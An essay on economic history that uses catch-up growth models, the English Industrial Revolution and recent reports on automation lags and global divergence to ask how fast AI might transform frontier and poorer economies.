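A Korean teenager who left the farm in 1965 was moving into kinds of work that already existed in Japan and the United States, so nobody in Seoul had to guess whether steelworks and shipyards would need workers. No country has finished adapting to AI, so young people today have no such example. The more the fast episodes owed their speed to copying other countries, the less they can guide expectations about AI.

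### The catch-up formula

In 1952 the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a late start could be an advantage. A backward country could borrow machines and methods that richer countries had taken generations to develop, so it could industrialise in a sudden spurt. He also thought that the further behind a country was, the more it depended on large institutions to raise money. Britain's early mill owners mostly reinvested their own profits, German industry relied on big banks, and in tsarist Russia the state raised the money through taxes. Late starters also held down their people's consumption more.

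The American economist Moses Abramovitz argued in 1986 that a country behind in technology catches up quickly if it also has "social capability", which includes schooling, experience of running large firms and stable government. A country without these can stay far behind for a very long time.

Economists often write the idea as a formula:

follower growth = frontier growth + λ × ln(frontier income ÷ own income)

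Income is GDP per head, ln is the natural logarithm, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which the country closes the gap. Suppose the frontier grows by 2 percent a year and λ is 3 percent. A country at one fifth of frontier income then grows by 6.8 percent a year (2 + 3 × 1.61), and a country at one half grows by 4.1 percent (2 + 3 × 0.69). At the frontier, the ratio of frontier income to the country's own income is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so growth is 2 percent.

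Growth therefore slows as a country catches up. With a λ of 3 percent, a country that starts at a fifth of frontier income needs 23 years to reach 45 percent of it. Japan went from about a fifth of American income to about 70 percent in the same number of years, between 1950 and 1973, which implies a λ of about 6 percent.

Mali shows how badly the formula can fail. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports that Mali's GDP per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. With a λ of 3 percent, the formula implies that Mali should be growing by nearly 12 percent a year. The formula describes the growth that a country's distance from the frontier makes possible, and Abramovitz's "social capability" refers to whatever lets the country achieve it.

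The formula also assumes that every follower automatically gets the frontier's growth in addition to its own catch-up growth. This assumption is harmless when the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, but it matters a great deal if AI makes the frontier grow much faster.

### What followers could copy

The followers in the ten episodes had at least five things that Britain had lacked when it industrialised:

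- Machines: Satsuma's cotton mill used English spinning machines, and Soviet engineers had an Indiana steelworks to work from.
- Laws: the Meiji constitution borrowed heavily from Prussia's.
- Sewers: in 1887 Japan hired a Scottish engineer, William Burton, who helped to plan Tokyo's water supply and drains. Pipe sewers were by then an established technology.
- Advisers: Morris Chang, who founded the chip maker TSMC in Taiwan, had worked for the American company Texas Instruments for 25 years.
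- Export markets: South Korean shirt makers could sell to American shoppers who were already rich enough to buy plenty of shirts.

Copying still took effort, as Japan's translators found, but it removed much of the risk because a follower could see that a design worked before paying for it.

### The first frontier transformation

England had no richer industrial country to copy, and its economy changed slowly. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 percent per decade until 1800 and by 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. Even at 5 percent per decade, productivity takes about 140 years to double.

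Nobody recorded England's output in 1250, so the estimates rely on wages and population, which historians can reconstruct fairly well. In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, more workers means less land for each of them, and wages fall:

wage = (1 − α) × A × (land ÷ workers)^α

A is productivity, and α measures how strongly a shortage of land pulls wages down. Between 1300 and 1450 the Black Death and later plagues halved the population, and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630 population and wages were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity cannot have grown much in between. During the seventeenth century wages began to rise above their earlier level for a given population, so productivity must have been growing.

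The method assumes that employers paid workers the value of what they added to output, which Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption for medieval England. Gregory Clark, using wages, rents and returns on capital, found that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. By the newer estimate, productivity was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, which fits better with what historians know about farming.

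Output grew much faster than productivity during the Industrial Revolution, largely because land came to matter less. Horses need pasture and firewood needs forest, but a coal mine takes up little land, so steam power let the economy grow without running short of land. On this account, wages stagnated during Engels' pause because the population grew so fast, not because factory owners kept the gains.

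Later frontier technologies also took decades to affect growth. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes a cheap way of making wrought iron that Britain developed in the late 1700s. It did little for growth until about 1815, when iron machinery became common. Ding argues that economic leadership goes to the country that uses a technology most widely, which need not be the one that invents it. Britain, France and Germany had stronger science than the United States in the late nineteenth century, but American industry adopted machine tools more widely, helped by new public universities that trained mechanical engineers. In January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Ding said that AI might take four decades to raise national productivity.

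### Central direction and decentralised search

Frey argues that catch-up and frontier growth need different institutions. An official who wants a steelworks can find out what a good one looks like, pay for it and check that it runs. Nobody in 1975 knew what the personal computer industry would look like, so many firms had to try different things and most had to fail.

His main cases are countries that did well at the first task and badly at the second. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, but its centrally run chip-making city, Zelenograd, could not keep up with Silicon Valley. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving how companies made things. This focus was less useful once software became central to innovation. French planning and Italian state-owned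 companies also suited predictable progress. In the United States, antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T opened their markets to new firms.

A slowdown near the frontier is weak evidence for this argument, because the catch-up formula predicts one regardless of a country's institutions. But the formula also predicts that growth will not fall below the frontier's rate. Japan's income per head fell from more than four-fifths of the American level in the early 1990s to about two-thirds by 2019, and ageing explains only part of the fall. This decline supports Frey better than the end of the postwar boom does.

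The American wartime research office and Operation Warp Speed are partial exceptions. Central funding worked at the frontier when the goal was clear and several teams were pursuing it, so Frey's distinction may be about whether anyone knows what to look for.

Frey's evidence about AI is out of date. In September 2025 he wrote that language models had become 10,000 times larger in five years but still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a set of puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Smaller systems that search through possible programs had passed 20 percent. In November 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the second version.

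Small competitors have improved almost as much. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's open contest. The winning score rose from 24.03 percent to 91.25 percent in a year, and all the winning systems are open source and can run offline. Large companies clearly have not stalled as Frey thought they might, but decentralised search is also doing well. His historical argument does not depend on these scores.

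### How far the difference carries over to AI

If past societies changed quickly only because they could copy others, their speed is weak evidence of how fast a country at the AI frontier can change. But AI might supply some of what a frontier country cannot copy from others. A government or company could ask it for a factory layout, a draft law or a training course, much as Meiji officials asked their foreign advisers.

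The Indiana steelworks, though, was already known to work. Croydon's first pipe sewers followed a sensible design and still failed. Someone has to build and test an AI's design too. Simulation can replace much of the testing for a computer chip, but not for a new kind of school.

Countries that caught up quickly also show how fast people can change the work they do, wherever the technology came from. Postwar Japan and South Korea moved about 15 percent of their workers out of farming each decade without a famine or a war at home. That is roughly the fastest change in work any large society has managed without mass death. A frontier country would probably find the same pace harder. Korean educators knew what skills factories and offices would need, whereas German officials retraining East Germans after 1990 had to guess which trades would last, and often guessed wrong.

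Most countries would not be at the AI frontier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, cites a Microsoft finding that only seven countries had a model among the world's best 200. The others would be adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, as Meiji Japan did. The history of catch-up growth applies directly to them, including the long record of countries that failed to catch up.

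### Coefficient Giving's ten-year lag

Coefficient Giving has modelled what could happen to those followers. The model treats the economy as a set of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine does:

output = (K ÷ f)^f × (L ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − f)

K is machines and other capital, L is labour, and f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f rises, output depends less on the number of workers, which grows slowly, and more on machines, which the economy can keep making. Growth speeds up for much the same reason it did in England when land became less important.

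The model assumes that f rises along an S-shaped curve for 15 years in frontier countries, until machines can do every task and growth reaches 18 percent a year. Poor countries follow the same curve ten years later, mainly because automation is less profitable where wages are low. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year. An employer would save $15,000 in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but lose $48,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. Higher interest rates and less reliable electricity also slow automation in poor countries.

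The length of the lag depends on how fast machines get cheaper:

lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If a country's ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times the frontier's, and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years (3.3 halvings × 3 years).

The model then compares two paths, with and without the lag, for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is $4,200. After 25 years, the lag leaves them with about a fifth of the income they would have had without it. This fivefold gap is between two futures for the same countries, not between rich and poor countries. Most of it comes from compound growth. By year 25 both paths have gone through the same 15-year take-off, but the path without the lag has also had ten years of 18 percent growth, which multiply income 5.2 times, while the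 other has had ten years of ordinary growth.

On these assumptions, shortening the lag by one year is worth $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of what the world produces in a year. The poor countries still end up far richer than they are now.

The result depends heavily on the 18 percent growth rate. The United States grew by about 2.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, one of the best long runs of any frontier economy. Coefficient Giving itself cites AI experts who, asked to imagine rapid progress in AI, forecast growth of about 5 percent a year in 2050. Ten years at 5 percent multiplies income only 1.6 times, so a ten-year lag would leave a much smaller gap. One can reply that those forecasts do not assume full automation, while the model does. That is a fair defence, but the fivefold gap then depends on robots being able to cook, build and drive as well as people.

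If AI automates only office work, Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point becomes "much less important", because poor countries could specialise in physical work and sell the results to richer ones. If robots take over factory work, they could remove the route used by countries that caught up. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, points out that the few countries that reached the frontier began with low-wage exports and reinvested the earnings. South Korea and Taiwan both did this. He also objects that many poor countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity, so assuming a fixed delay is too optimistic. Coefficient Giving agrees that it probably is.

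AI could also shorten the lag. A Nigerian firm that lacks the engineers to run a chemical plant might manage with an AI system's advice. Coefficient Giving calls this a reason for hope, but doubts that the benefit outweighs the cost of the machines.

The model leaves out the catch-up term. Its follower countries retrace the frontier's path at the frontier's speed, whereas Japan and South Korea grew much faster than Britain or the United States had at similar incomes. The catch-up formula has the opposite fault, because it gives followers the frontier's new growth immediately. Suppose the frontier is growing by 18 percent a year while a poor country that the new growth hasn't reached is still growing by 2 percent. The poor country falls behind by 16 percentage points a year, and at a fifth of frontier income the catch-up term offsets less than 5 of them.

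After the take-off, poor countries' growth depends on whether AI's gains come mainly as ideas or as equipment. If these countries can copy the ideas for free, they could grow faster than the frontier and close the gap, as postwar Japan nearly did. Coefficient Giving expects the gains to come largely as expensive machines, so it does not want to rely on poor countries catching up this way.

### A second divergence, slow organisations, or conquest

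The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", the historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Its report collects estimates of how much AI will add to GDP, most of them over about ten years. They run from around 1 percent, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 45 percent, the top of a range in a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. The wide range mostly reflects disagreement among economists about how many tasks AI will do. The Council leaves out the case that Coefficient Giving models, in which AI could do everything people can.

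The Council found that adoption of AI closely follows income, though middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, a large share for the size of their economies. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity. Judging by these figures, the poorest countries are most at risk from a new divergence. The report also argues for the Trump administration's policies, and it covers who is ahead in much more detail than how others could catch up.

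Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, in rich countries as well as poor ones. They think AI will be transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but a promising drug that AI finds in a day would still need years of clinical trials. They treat this as a reason to redesign the trials, and criticise people who cite such bottlenecks only to dismiss the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier form of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. According to *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the comparison holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

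History gives this view strong but incomplete support. American factories, under no pressure to hurry, took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. After Pearl Harbor, car makers switched to building bombers in about two years, and in 2020 regulators reviewed vaccine data as it arrived. Organisations can change much faster than usual when a government makes the change a high priority and pays for it, but these emergencies lasted only a few years and most people expected life to return to normal afterwards.

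In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) considers an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which AI reaches human level and a small elite controls it. He thinks the closest precedent for that outcome is "the cultural devastation of indigenous societies by colonialism", but he does not claim that it is the best guide to AI in general.

In his scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they want growth and fear foreign rivals, and those companies absorb much of the economy. The elite then no longer needs other people as workers or soldiers, so it has less reason to pay for schools or tolerate elections. People stop learning skills that AI has made worthless, and human productivity collapses. Output could fall even with highly capable machines.

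The comparison with colonialism fits the last step best, since colonised peoples often lost the use of their skills along with the customs that had given them status. It fits the other steps less well, because much of the death in the Americas came from diseases to which people had no immunity, and European settlers wanted the land itself. Carvalho mentions the samurai, whose swordsmanship was no use against conscripts with rifles, as a milder case. But more than half of samurai households eventually found an income in the new state or in business. Meiji Japan was very short of officials, teachers and managers, and it is unclear whether an economy with human-level AI would be short of workers of any kind.

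### Labour and decisions

Nearly all the governments in the ten episodes needed most people to work, which gave even powerless people some leverage. After the famine the Soviet state made concessions to peasants because it needed the next harvest, and South Korean factories could not run without the workers who went on strike in 1987. The main exception is the Gulf states, which could manage without their citizens' labour. The idea of an intelligence curse is a generalisation from their case.

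Carvalho argues that earlier automation mostly replaced physical effort, so workers could move to jobs that needed more thought. If AI becomes better than people at thinking too, there may be few higher-valued jobs left to move into. The Council points out that most American workers now do kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940, and that radiologists, whom some experts expected AI to replace, were in record demand in 2025. These examples show that partial automation can raise demand for a job, but not what happens when machines can also do the new jobs.

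Past machines did not make decisions. An automatic telephone exchange connected callers to the numbers they dialled, but AT&T managers decided which cities got one. AI agents can already choose their own steps in a long task, and a government or company could let them choose what to produce or whom to hire.

In every past transformation, leaders had to work through people, who sometimes objected, as Ukrainian party committees did over the grain quotas of 1932. An AI system that allocated grain would have had no reason to fear arrest, so it might have reported the true harvest to Moscow. But it might also have collected the full quota from starving villages without any official hesitating. The ten episodes do not show which effect would be stronger, and that would depend on who controlled the system and what they wanted from it.

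### Rapid progress, slow statistics

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, a 16-fold rise in 13 months.

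National productivity statistics had shown nothing comparable by late 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour was 1.9 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, close to the average annual growth since the late 1940s. The figure predates nearly all of the rise in the index, so it cannot show whether the new systems are raising productivity. The Council of Economic Advisers calls productivity a lagging indicator and notes that many of the gains of the 1990s came from investments in the 1970s and 1980s. In September 2025 only about 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services.

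The index's freelance projects may also be unusually easy for AI to take on. They come with a written brief and a client who will judge the result, whereas much of a manager's job is deciding what needs doing. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise expected trouble with open-ended work in the real world. The jump on the index partly counters both views, because freelance projects are much messier than puzzles, but the best agent still fails at more than half of them.

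AI's economic effect should appear first in freelance work. A client can send a brief to an AI system without rebuilding a factory or retraining anyone, so if AI's capability determines how quickly its effects appear, freelancers' orders and pay should change within months. A hospital or an insurance company has to reorganise before it gains much, and the history of electricity suggests this could take far longer. If national productivity also jumps within a few years, that will be good evidence that AI is spreading faster than any earlier frontier technology.
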